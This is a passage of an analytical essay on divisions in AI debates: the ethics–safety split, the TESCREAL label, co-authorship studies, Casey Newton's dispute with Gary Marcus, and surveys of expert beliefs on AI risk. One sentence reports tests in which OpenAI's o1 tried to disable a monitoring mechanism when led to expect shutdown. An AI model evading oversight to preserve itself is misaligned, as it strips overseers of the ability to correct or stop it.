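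Bender has a strong case on the history, and much of the evidence for it comes from people who want to bring the groups together. Bristow and colleagues trace Ethics to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and Alignment to mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory and to a community motivated by existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) also describes separate origins, connecting AI safety with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and AI ethics with a longer tradition of studying how algorithms affect society. Roytburg and Miller give a similar history and still call the gap a schism.

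Her objection also challenges calls to build bridges between the two groups. Reconciliation assumes that the groups were once together, and in her view they never were. If one group's work is worthless, a bridge mainly benefits that group, which gains respectability from the association, while the other group loses time it could have spent on people whom AI is harming. From this position, asking both sides to listen to each other is itself partisan. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some people reject bridging for reasons like these. They believe these people are a minority but give no figures.

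Cooperation does not require a shared past, however. People who have never thought of themselves as colleagues can still sign a letter about deepfakes. Bender's argument therefore does more damage to proposals for a merged field or a shared identity than to agreements on single measures. Some ethics researchers have also set a condition for cooperation. They want safety researchers to admit that, whether or not the danger is real, talk of extinction benefits AI companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing regulators' attention to distant dangers. Safety researchers could accept that without giving up any belief about the risk.

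### TESCREAL, a typology made by critics

Bristow and colleagues describe a typology in order to weaken it. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres built one in order to criticise the people in it. Their acronym, TESCREAL, covers seven sets of ideas:

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement.
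- Singularitarianism centres on the expectation that AI will soon surpass human intelligence.
- Cosmism looks forward to settling space and remaking the universe.
- Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism complete the list.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these seven ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can do, and that the ideas descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) describes the three kinds of evidence they use: the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and on money passing between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. From this evidence, Gebru and Torres conclude that the seven have several features in common: shared ancestors and members, an expectation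 of either paradise or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes such as an obsession with IQ, and support from very rich people.

The acronym TESCREAL began as an abbreviation to "economize and streamline the discussion" in a paper. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the paper had become unmanageable because each person in it needed a list of affiliations. Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the singularity, worked closely with a leading Cosmist, has ties to the rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

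Bostrom is a good illustration of the TESCREAL acronym because he fits it almost perfectly, but one person who belongs to seven groups does not show that members of any one group usually belong to the other six. To show that, a researcher would have to survey members of a group, such as effective altruists, and count how many are also transhumanists. Gebru and Torres's sources mostly concern prominent people, so Converse's warning about elites and their followers applies here.

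Ozy Brennan argues in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that Torres rarely separates what people believe from the assumptions behind the conversations they take part in. In Brennan's experience, it is not unusual for effective altruists to accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI but reject transhumanism. Brennan also objects to inferring dangerous conduct from strange thought experiments, because moral philosophers of every school discuss repugnant choices and Torres has found little evidence that effective altruists act on the ones they discuss.

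But Brennan thinks the label has a use. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that descendants of humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find much alike because both accept elections and free speech. Gebru and Torres go further and treat doomers and accelerationists as two wings of one movement.

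Gebru and Torres partly answer the charge of conflation. Jaiswal reports that they accept that some people working towards AGI do not hold these worldviews, but argue that the ideology still drives the race. This claim is about the project's origins and funding, so it could be true even if most engineers had never heard of Cosmism. It does not answer the complaint that a person who holds one of the seven views gets blamed for the rest. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru herself linked the views more loosely, saying that the "REAL" part does not have to be transhumanist and that all seven share the wish to maximise some kind of utility, while Torres called transhumanism the backbone.

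The argument from ancestry is also weak because, as Bristow and colleagues point out, a research field can have objectionable origins and develop in a valuable direction. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, a general idea that many people accept, and a conception, one detailed interpretation of it. The TESCREAL critique is aimed at a conception of AI safety that gives AGI a grand place in human history. A person can reject that conception and keep the concept of preventing disasters.

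Andreessen, one of the label's targets, has since described himself for a while as a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile, according to Truthdig, though it is unclear whether he meant it seriously. Torres's reference entry, *TESCREAL*, now describes a "movement" that dates from the early 1990s and an ideology called "TESCREALism". This looks like reification, in which an abbreviation for a list of affiliations has become the name of a group with a history. But the change has come mostly from the people who coined the label, and few of those it describes have begun to act as members.

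### Counting papers

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI ethics and AI safety research are by studying co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that were not about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers that matched only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and 9.5% of the papers matched both.

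Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations joined people in the same category. The figure would be about 50% if two groups of equal size chose co-authors without regard to category. A chain of at most five co-author links led from a safety researcher to a given ethics researcher in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

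Roytburg and Miller's finding that contact between the fields depends on very few people is less secure. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with ethics and safety, since in any network like this one a few people write with a great many others. They also call the connections fragile because that share fell to zero when they removed the 100 best-connected authors, but it fell to zero in their randomised networks too.

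The classification of authors also suggests that the two groups are not closed. Among authors with at least two papers, 27% used only safety vocabulary, 22% used only ethics vocabulary and 51% used both. The mixed share is partly a result of the counting method, because each additional paper is another chance to match a keyword from the other list. Only about 9% of authors with a single paper were mixed.

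In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers are about and how they treat the other field. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They therefore assigned each paper to a field by its source, whatever its author believed.

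One of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper to categories of risk and remedy drawn from both fields. Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one field, such as facial recognition in ethics and self-improving AI in safety. Both fields covered others, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, but they often approached the same subject differently. Ethics researchers who study explanations ask whether people can understand and challenge a machine's decision about them, while safety researchers examine the inside of a model to monitor and control it.

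Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also distinguish four ways a paper can deal with the divide. They had a language model score 3,536 papers from 1 to 4 on how much each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They treated scores of 3 or 4 as high.

| Mode | Meaning | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Does not deal with the other field in substance | 3,373 | 95.4% |
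| Compartmentalized coexistence | Sets both fields' concerns side by side without examining their disagreements | 72 | 2.0% |
| Critical bridging | Examines disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 | 1.7% |
| Radical confrontation | Tries to discredit the other field | 32 | 0.9% |

The 95.4% figure is less serious than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on correcting errors in a robot's training may leave out discrimination because it is about something else. Most specialised papers in any two neighbouring fields might score the same way, and the study includes no other pair for comparison.

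The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers rated 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their ratings where they were persuaded, so the later figures are not an independent check.

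Open hostility was rare, but ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing (1.48% against 0.34%). Safety papers were more likely to try to bridge the two fields (2.14% against 1.19%). This fits Bender's position, and also the complaint that safety research attracts the funding, since people who think another field is taking their resources have more reason to attack it.

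Papers that engaged with the other field most often discussed whose values an AI system should follow. Roughly a third each of the bridging and confrontational papers covered moral reasoning or training systems on human preferences, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers. No bridging or confrontational paper covered making systems robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend more bridging, but only of research problems. They leave open whether anyone can or should bring together the two communities or their worldviews, and they accept that confrontation is sometimes better. Bender's objection is much weaker against such a narrow proposal.

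### Separate papers and separate beliefs

Neither study surveyed people about their beliefs. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and both want governments to license large models. One works on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers intended, and the other works on bias in hiring. They may never write a paper together or cite each other, so a co-authorship network would place them in different camps. It's also possible that two people who share an office and a method write ten papers together but disagree about the risk of extinction.

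Roytburg and Miller accept that they measured social and institutional separation, and they suspect that the barriers are more social than intellectual. Bo and colleagues offer some support for this. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, grouping them by type of work. Every group valued research with human participants, but technical researchers valued it less and collaborated less with other disciplines. Differences in training and preferred methods could therefore separate people who worry about the same things. Most participants came through a conference meant to unite the two fields, though, so they were probably friendlier to each other than researchers in general.

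The bibliometric evidence thus supports a real divide in who works with whom, but it leaves open whether people's beliefs come in packages. It also can't settle whether the divide is a "schism", because the papers date from 2018 onwards, and showing whether the groups were ever together would require earlier ones.

### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Much of the bitterness between the camps comes from the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is doing now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this claim and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". If the claim is right, the two camps compete for attention whatever their members think of each other.

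*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Two took place in the United States, and one was split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the second and third experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

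In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. The result that best supported the distraction claim came from the second experiment, where these readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in that experiment thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

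This is good evidence that reading about one danger does not reduce people's concern about the other. The quarrel between researchers, however, is largely about money, jobs and legislators' time, which are limited in a way that concern is not, since a grant spent on one risk cannot be spent on the other. Gebru told Truthdig that she felt the people funding the pursuit of AGI were preventing her from doing her job, and no survey of newspaper readers could show whether she was right. The experiments also measured reactions to only a handful of headlines, so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of coverage.

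Public opinion may give the two camps a practical reason to cooperate. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, but that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, someone who mainly fears extinction might do best to campaign on harms that people can already see.

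Hoes announced the findings by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a writer who takes existential risk seriously called the phrase obnoxious but accepted the result, reasoning that any bias Hoes had would have favored the opposite result. Hoes was in effect a surprising validator, because her scorn for the other side's fears made her more convincing to that side.

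## Casey Newton's two camps of AI critics and Gary Marcus's reply

A description of AI ethics or AI safety covers thousands of researchers, so it can be accurate on average and still be wrong about many of them. In December 2024, the journalist Casey Newton described a camp of AI critics and linked it to one person, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who published a reply the next day. Readers can therefore compare the beliefs Newton attributed to the camp with what Marcus says he believes.

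### Two camps and one name

Newton writes the technology newsletter Platformer and co-hosts the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork. He wrote *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* for Platformer after a conference in Berkeley where engineers, safety researchers, academics and others discussed the future of AI. He had noticed a gulf between "external" critics, who post about AI on social networks and in newsletters, and "internal" critics, who build or study it. In his view, the external critics think AI is "fake and sucks", while the internal critics think it is "real and dangerous". Newton agreed with the internal critics.

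He credited the "fake and sucks" camp with four beliefs:

1. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot become superintelligent, because they make predictions and do not understand concepts as people do.
2. Larger models, more training data and more computing power now bring smaller gains.
3. These limits are permanent, and AI companies may never get round them.
4. Silicon Valley will probably never earn back what it has spent on AI.

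Newton thought the camp also believed, but rarely said, that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and that language models will fail like NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market collapsed. He said he had come to associate this view with Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016.

A little later, Newton conceded that "Marcus doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly." He named Marcus anyway because Marcus's arguments lend academic credentials to people who do say it. But a camp can find someone's arguments useful without that person belonging to it. Marcus compared Newton's reasoning to saying that Taylor Swift doesn't endorse murder but that some murderers probably like her music.

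Newton had also exchanged emails with Marcus before publishing, and reported that Marcus expects powerful AI to arrive but doubts that generative AI will deliver it. Only readers who continued past the list of beliefs to the end of the article could use this to correct part of the portrayal.

### Marcus's own account

Marcus set out his beliefs in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. The table compares them, and a few remarks from his later reply, with what Newton wrote.

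| Question | View Newton gave the camp | Marcus's stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI real? | No, it is fake | Of course. He uses speech recognition and web search almost every day |
| Are language models any good? | They suck | They are wildly overrated, though some people have uses for them |
| Do more data and computing power still help? | Less and less | He agrees and would bet a lot on it |
| Are the limits permanent? | Yes | Progress needs new ideas, including hybrid systems that contain language models |
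| Will the investment pay off? | Probably never | Unlikely |
| Will superintelligence arrive? | Not soon, if ever | AGI will come, but not soon |
| What will become of language models? | They will go the way of NFTs | They will survive as one tool among many, even if company valuations fall |
| Is AI dangerous? | The camp has a blind spot about growing harms | Language models are already dangerous |

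Newton was nearly right about diminishing returns and about the money, but wrong about whether Marcus thinks the limits are permanent, about the fate of language models and, above all, about danger. A reader who relied on Newton's label would not guess that Marcus wants a global treaty on AI, or that he thinks even a 5% chance of being wrong about diminishing returns is reason to start preparing now.

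Newton wrote about superintelligence, while Marcus answered about AGI, which is a lower bar. In Marcus's opinion, they also agree that neither is close, so the dispute comes down to the words "if ever". Those words fit the technology critic Paris Marx, who called AGI little more than a science-fiction dream in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* and criticised Marcus for expecting superintelligence. Newton had combined the opinions of people who disagree with each other and associated Marcus with the result.

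Marcus's wording made it easier to misread him as predicting that AI would disappear. Newton quoted him as saying that it would "soon flame out". In an earlier remark, also in Newton's essay, Marcus had limited the claim to the generative AI field "at least at current valuations". AI companies could lose value and the technology still survive, as happened with internet companies after 2000.

The meaning of "AI" was also unclear. Newton said he would use it to mean generative AI, but Marcus suspected that several of the successes Newton listed came from other kinds of system. One of the founders of the news site 404 Media (2024) made the same complaint on its podcast. Nobody in the dispute thinks AI is fake if the term includes web search and navigation, but many people think language models are overrated. The phrase "AI is fake and sucks" blurs these two claims, and Marcus ended up having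 to answer for the sillier claim that AI in the broad sense is fake.

Marcus also objected that Newton had treated him as representative of a whole field, and he listed fifteen other critics of language models, including Emily Bender and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane. Readers who know AI scepticism only through Marcus may assume he is typical of sceptics, just as readers in Levendusky and Malhotra's experiments took the hostile individuals in an article to be typical of their party.

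### Weak systems can be dangerous

Marcus's main logical objection was that Newton had offered a false choice, because whether AI works well and whether it is dangerous are separate questions. Marcus thinks language models are both unreliable and dangerous, which puts him partly in each camp. He wrote that a system that can't tell fact from fiction can still produce propaganda, and one that makes things up could be used to help choose targets for weapons.

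In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, distinguishes two ways a new technology can go wrong. It may work as intended, but on a larger scale and with unexpected results, or institutions may come to depend on it although nobody has fixed its flaws. His example, ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to detect gunfire, raised both worries. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported on whether such surveillance invaded people's privacy, a worry that depends on the microphones working. In 2024 the paper reported on an audit that found the system wasted New York police officers' time. Karpf says police forces had by then spent millions on it and harassed many Black people because of its errors. The harm came from the system's failure, so a critic who said it didn't work was also warning that it was dangerous.

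The 404 Media podcast gave the similar example of faulty software that employers use to filter job applications. The host who described it was fairly sympathetic to Newton and thought he had just described the two ends of a spectrum. But a spectrum has the same problem as two camps, because somebody who thinks AI is both unreliable and dangerous has no place on it. Stiefel noted in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk* that many people online thought the sceptics belonged in both camps.

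Newton ended by observing that both crowds think AI could go "really, really badly", so he was not claiming that sceptics consider it harmless. He argued that people who expect the bubble to burst take comfort from that and fail to prepare for more capable systems. Marcus replied that AI sceptics are hardly known for comforting people, since they spend much of their time documenting risks. That is a fair answer on behalf of the sceptics he listed, but some of their readers may well hear "this is a bubble" and stop worrying.

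The writer Edward Ongweso Jr. (2024), in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, called Newton's scheme "at best useless" because it leaves out finances, political economy and technical detail, and because it misrepresents the only critic it names. He argued that calling AI "real" cannot explain why people use chatbots or why employers introduce them. This would remain true even if Newton had sorted every critic correctly, but it asks a lot of two labels that Newton offered to explain a disagreement, not an industry. Ongweso's better point is that Newton used the number of users as proof that AI is real but said little about what they were using it for.

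Karpf admitted that anyone who searched his social media posts could surely find him saying some version of "AI is fake and it sucks", probably while laughing at a headline. He says something different in his longer essays. The admission helps to explain where the camp came from. Newton described a group by its jokes, and many people who make those jokes express more careful opinions elsewhere.

### Newton's answer

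Newton replied to his critics in Platformer's *What I learned from the "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. According to Karpf, Newton still thought that his framing was fair and that the sceptics were kidding themselves. Marx says Newton cited his past reporting on deepfakes to show that he knew about AI's present harms.

Marcus said in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that Newton also accused sceptics of intellectual dishonesty and of having little interest in whether larger models might lead to superintelligence. Marcus called this a lie, because his newsletter had discussed the question since its first post. He explained that by diminishing returns he meant that models were still improving, but more slowly than between 2019 and 2022. As evidence, he cited a benchmark on which Google's Gemini 2 scored 35.1 and Gemini 1.5 had scored 34.3.

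After spending several paragraphs protesting that his own views did not fit a stereotype, Marcus stereotyped Newton in turn, calling him a fan boy and a cheerleader for optimists. Yet Newton had placed himself among people who think AI is dangerous. His original essay also drew attention to tests that a fan of the industry would be unlikely to dwell on, in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable a monitoring mechanism 5% of the time when it was led to believe that it faced shutdown.

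The quarrel grew more bitter, as critics of typologies would expect, but this is weak evidence for their case. Marcus had already endured years of ridicule from the heads of AI companies, and Newton accused sceptics of "phony comforts" in his title. A polite article about the same two camps might have caused much less anger.

### Riley's many groups

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education and calls himself an AI sceptic, thought the solution was a more detailed classification. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) described eight groups: cognitive scientists, researchers on language and the brain, critics of AI art and writing, educators, scholars who study technology as a tool of oppression, "neo-Luddite" commentators, sceptics of AI doom, and people who explain how the technology works. He summarised each group's beliefs, named some members and asked whether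 they think AI is fake or that it sucks.

He answered no for seven of the eight groups. Some members work, or have worked, in the industry. Riley's cognitive scientists include François Chollet, who had recently left Google DeepMind, and Murray Shanahan, who was still there. This undermines Newton's suggestion that the sceptics are outsiders and the people who take AI seriously are insiders.

Riley's answer for the neo-Luddites was "kind of". This group consists of the journalists Ed Zitron and Brian Merchant, along with Amy Castor and David Gerard, who write the blog Pivot to AI. Riley says they think AI sucks and may soon be abandoned, as NFTs were. When he pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and Pivot to AI. Riley concluded that Newton had mistaken one branch of the movement for the whole movement.

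The camp Newton described did roughly exist, but he named the wrong person as its example. It also had an audience, as Zitron's newsletter has a reported 80,000 subscribers, according to The Argument's 2026 critique of him, *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. Zitron would have been a better example for Newton's essay, and harder to dismiss as a straw man.

Riley gave Marcus the ninth entry on his list, the "Gary Marcus Wing", and immediately pointed out that Marcus is "a real person, not a 'wing'". Marcus belongs with the cognitive scientists, could also be grouped with the sceptics of doom, and shares some concerns with the critics of AI art, but he is not a neo-Luddite. Riley is friends with Marcus and could see that he didn't fit into any single group. He also wrote that many of the other people on his list play several roles. If he had known each of them as well as he knew Marcus,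 he might have needed a separate entry for each.

Riley's finer scheme flattens people's views less, mainly because each label implies less about the person. Newton's camp came with four beliefs and a conclusion, while membership in Riley's technical group implies little more than an interest in how AI works, where it fails and what odd things it produces. Riley placed the programmer Simon Willison in that group with a question mark. Willison (2024) linked to the taxonomy on his blog and said the placement sounded right to him. One acceptance is not much evidence, but it shows that a person may accept a label that implies little about them.

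Riley's groups are more accurate but less useful for predicting people's views, because they follow professions and subjects more than answers to disputed questions. If we know that someone is a teacher who worries about students outsourcing their thinking, we still know little about when they expect AGI or whether they would support a treaty. A newcomer learns whom to read on each subject, but gets less help in working out why the critics disagree.

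Riley also oversimplified some people's views himself. He described the neo-Luddites in four short sentences, using three to say that something sucks, and added that "This is not the wing for nuance." Yet Karpf quotes Merchant, a member of that wing, advising readers to be nervous about AI services "for the right reasons", which would suit the "real and dangerous" camp just as well. Riley gave the caveats to the people he knew and liked. Most people who write typologies probably do the same, and adding more groups does not change that. Letting one person belong to several groups, as Riley did only for Marcus, would help more.

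His reply also shows that people can reject a description of their group and still embrace the group. Riley wrote that he wanted to foster AI scepticism and called it "our movement". Marcus accepts the word "skeptic" and thinks scepticism deserves study as an intellectual movement. Both already saw themselves as sceptics, so this is not a clear case of reification. But Newton's attack gave scattered critics an occasion to speak as members of one movement, even while they insisted that it was varied.

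### What Newton got right

Newton's best defence is that he had identified a real dispute about what AI could do, and that some people really were dismissing AI. The journalist Max Read thought in 2025 that Newton was targeting a dismissive mood on social media more than any rigorous critic, and admitted that the mood annoyed him too. Belshaw, in *Anti-anti-AI sentiment*, welcomed Newton's essay because much of the hand-wringing he saw came from people who had evidently hardly used a language model. But even this mood is hard to define. A reader of Read's newsletter who identified as a Luddite explained that calling AI "fake" referred to the industry's economics, and that the technology was obviously real.

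Newton also had evidence that the sceptics needed to answer. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year. He accused sceptics of "staring at the floor" while engineers raised the ceiling. Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, but GPT-4 later answered them correctly. Marcus responded that companies train new models on the published examples, and that the models still fail on slight variations. Experiments could help settle this disagreement about evidence by testing models on fresh questions of the same type. Karpf sided with Marcus overall but conceded that sceptics had often refused to admit how fast AI was improving. He added that AI companies had made plenty of wrong predictions too, and that critics should be stricter with predictions that have more money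 and power behind them.

Two years later, Newton's view of the trend looks much better than Marcus's. In December 2024, Marcus wrote that nobody had come close to a robust solution to the weaknesses he had found in GPT-3, including those in mathematical reasoning. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes that the work included 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. He mocks "stochastic parrots", an old dismissive term for language models, in the title of his post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

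Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that Alpöge had guided the models for months and denied that AGI had arrived. He maintains that his technical argument has held up. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he described Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code as "neurosymbolic", meaning it combines a neural network with conventional rule-based code, and took its success as proof that size alone was not enough. He may be right about that and still have underestimated how far systems built around language models would get. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, though he still thought the bubble was about to burst.

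None of this affects whether Newton described Marcus fairly. If Marcus underestimated AI, Newton was entitled to say so, but not to attribute to him beliefs that Marcus had denied in an email that same day. The description would have been just as inaccurate if AI progress had stopped in 2025 and Marcus's forecasts had looked better.

Marcus's later conduct is a better test of Newton's description of him. In September 2026 he called for a public boycott of generative AI and a pause in building systems that people cannot trust. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) put the chance of human extinction low and the chance of dystopia high, and said the trouble with current machines was that they were too unreliable, not too smart. He was still calling language models unreliable and dangerous, but many people would expect his call for a pause to come from a doomer.

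## Do beliefs about AI risk come in packages?

Critics of a typology can always find someone who does not fit it, and its author can always reply that most people do. Surveys help decide who is right, because researchers can ask the same people several questions and see which answers go together.

### Field's two perspectives

Severin Field worried that online arguments about AI had become tribal and wanted to know why experts differ so widely about the chance of a catastrophe. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Field sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, 87 reached the last third of the questionnaire. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

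Field wrote nine statements based on the main objections to AI safety from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Average, safety | Average, academic | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
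| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
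| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field then looked for answers that went together. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they don't tend to rise or fall together. Field linked answers in a network if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. People who thought AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" perspective. People who held these beliefs also tended to want AGI sooner. People with the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" perspective expect AIs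 to have drives for self-preservation and want researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

Field concludes that experts "cluster into two viewpoints", but the network groups statements, not people. Statements can be correlated without the people who hold them forming two groups. Height and shoe size are correlated, for example, but most people are somewhere in the middle. To show that experts form two groups, Field would have had to sort the respondents themselves and check that few fell in between.

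Many respondents to Field's survey probably held beliefs from both the camp that sees AI as a tool and the camp that sees it as an agent. In the survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, a tool belief, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, an agent belief. Since those figures add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both. The two statements are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to take it seriously.

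The links are also weaker than the word "worldview" suggests. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25 squared). Field drew the network from the five statements with the strongest correlations and left out the other four. Some of the five nearly restate each other. For example, anyone who is sure that we can turn off a dangerous AI has an obvious reason to think the risks are overstated. Whether AIs deserve moral concern is a more independent question, and answers to it were only weakly related to the other answers.

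Safety researchers stand out in the table, but their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three warned about technological dangers, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions hardly changed, which Field takes as a sign of robust worldviews. But with roughly 20 people per passage, the survey could have missed a moderate effect, and few people revise their view of AI after reading for five minutes.

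The tool perspective may have a different explanation. Field found that 15% of the experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the safety literature. It's equally possible that people read it because they are already worried.

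### How common a full package would be

A hypothetical example shows how beliefs can be strongly linked without dividing people into camps. Suppose there are eight yes-or-no questions about AI risk, worded so that "yes" is always the worried answer, and half the population says yes to each. Someone holds a full package if all eight of their answers are the same. If the beliefs are independent, there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations of answers, and two of them are full packages, so about 0.8% of people hold one.

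Now suppose that the beliefs are related. Each answer depends on a score from a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) centred on zero, and a person says yes when the score is positive. Every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5. We can build such scores by drawing nine independent numbers, Z0 to Z8, from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and setting

Xi = (Zi − Z0) / √2, for i = 1 to 8.

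Z0 works like a general outlook that affects all eight beliefs, while each of the other numbers affects only one. Dividing by √2 keeps the variance of each score at 1. Any two scores share only Z0, which accounts for half the variance of each, so their correlation is 0.5.

The score Xi is positive exactly when Zi is greater than Z0. All eight scores are therefore positive only when Z0 is the smallest of the nine draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so this happens one time in nine. All eight are negative when Z0 is the largest, which also happens one time in nine. The share of people with a full package is

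2 / (8 + 1) = 2/9, or about 22%.

Full packages are now 28 times as common as they would be by chance, but 78% of people still hold mixed views. Z0 is equally likely to have any rank among the nine draws, so every number of yes answers from zero to eight is equally common, and as many people split four and four as say yes to everything. A researcher who surveyed this population and drew a network like Field's would find all eight beliefs linked, even though the population contains no camps.

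With a correlation of 0.25 between every pair of scores, the share of full packages falls to about 8%.

Individual people who don't fit either camp can't show whether beliefs about AI risk come in packages. One forum reader agreed with six statements from one side of a typology and two from the other. If that reader had answered eight questions like these, the probability of a six-two split would be about 22% whether the beliefs were independent or correlated at 0.5.

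The same arithmetic shows how accurately a camp label predicts a person's answers. An author who knows one answer and assumes that the other seven match will get each of them right two-thirds of the time, which is better than tossing a coin. But all seven guesses will be right for only 22% of people.

### Sorting people instead of statements

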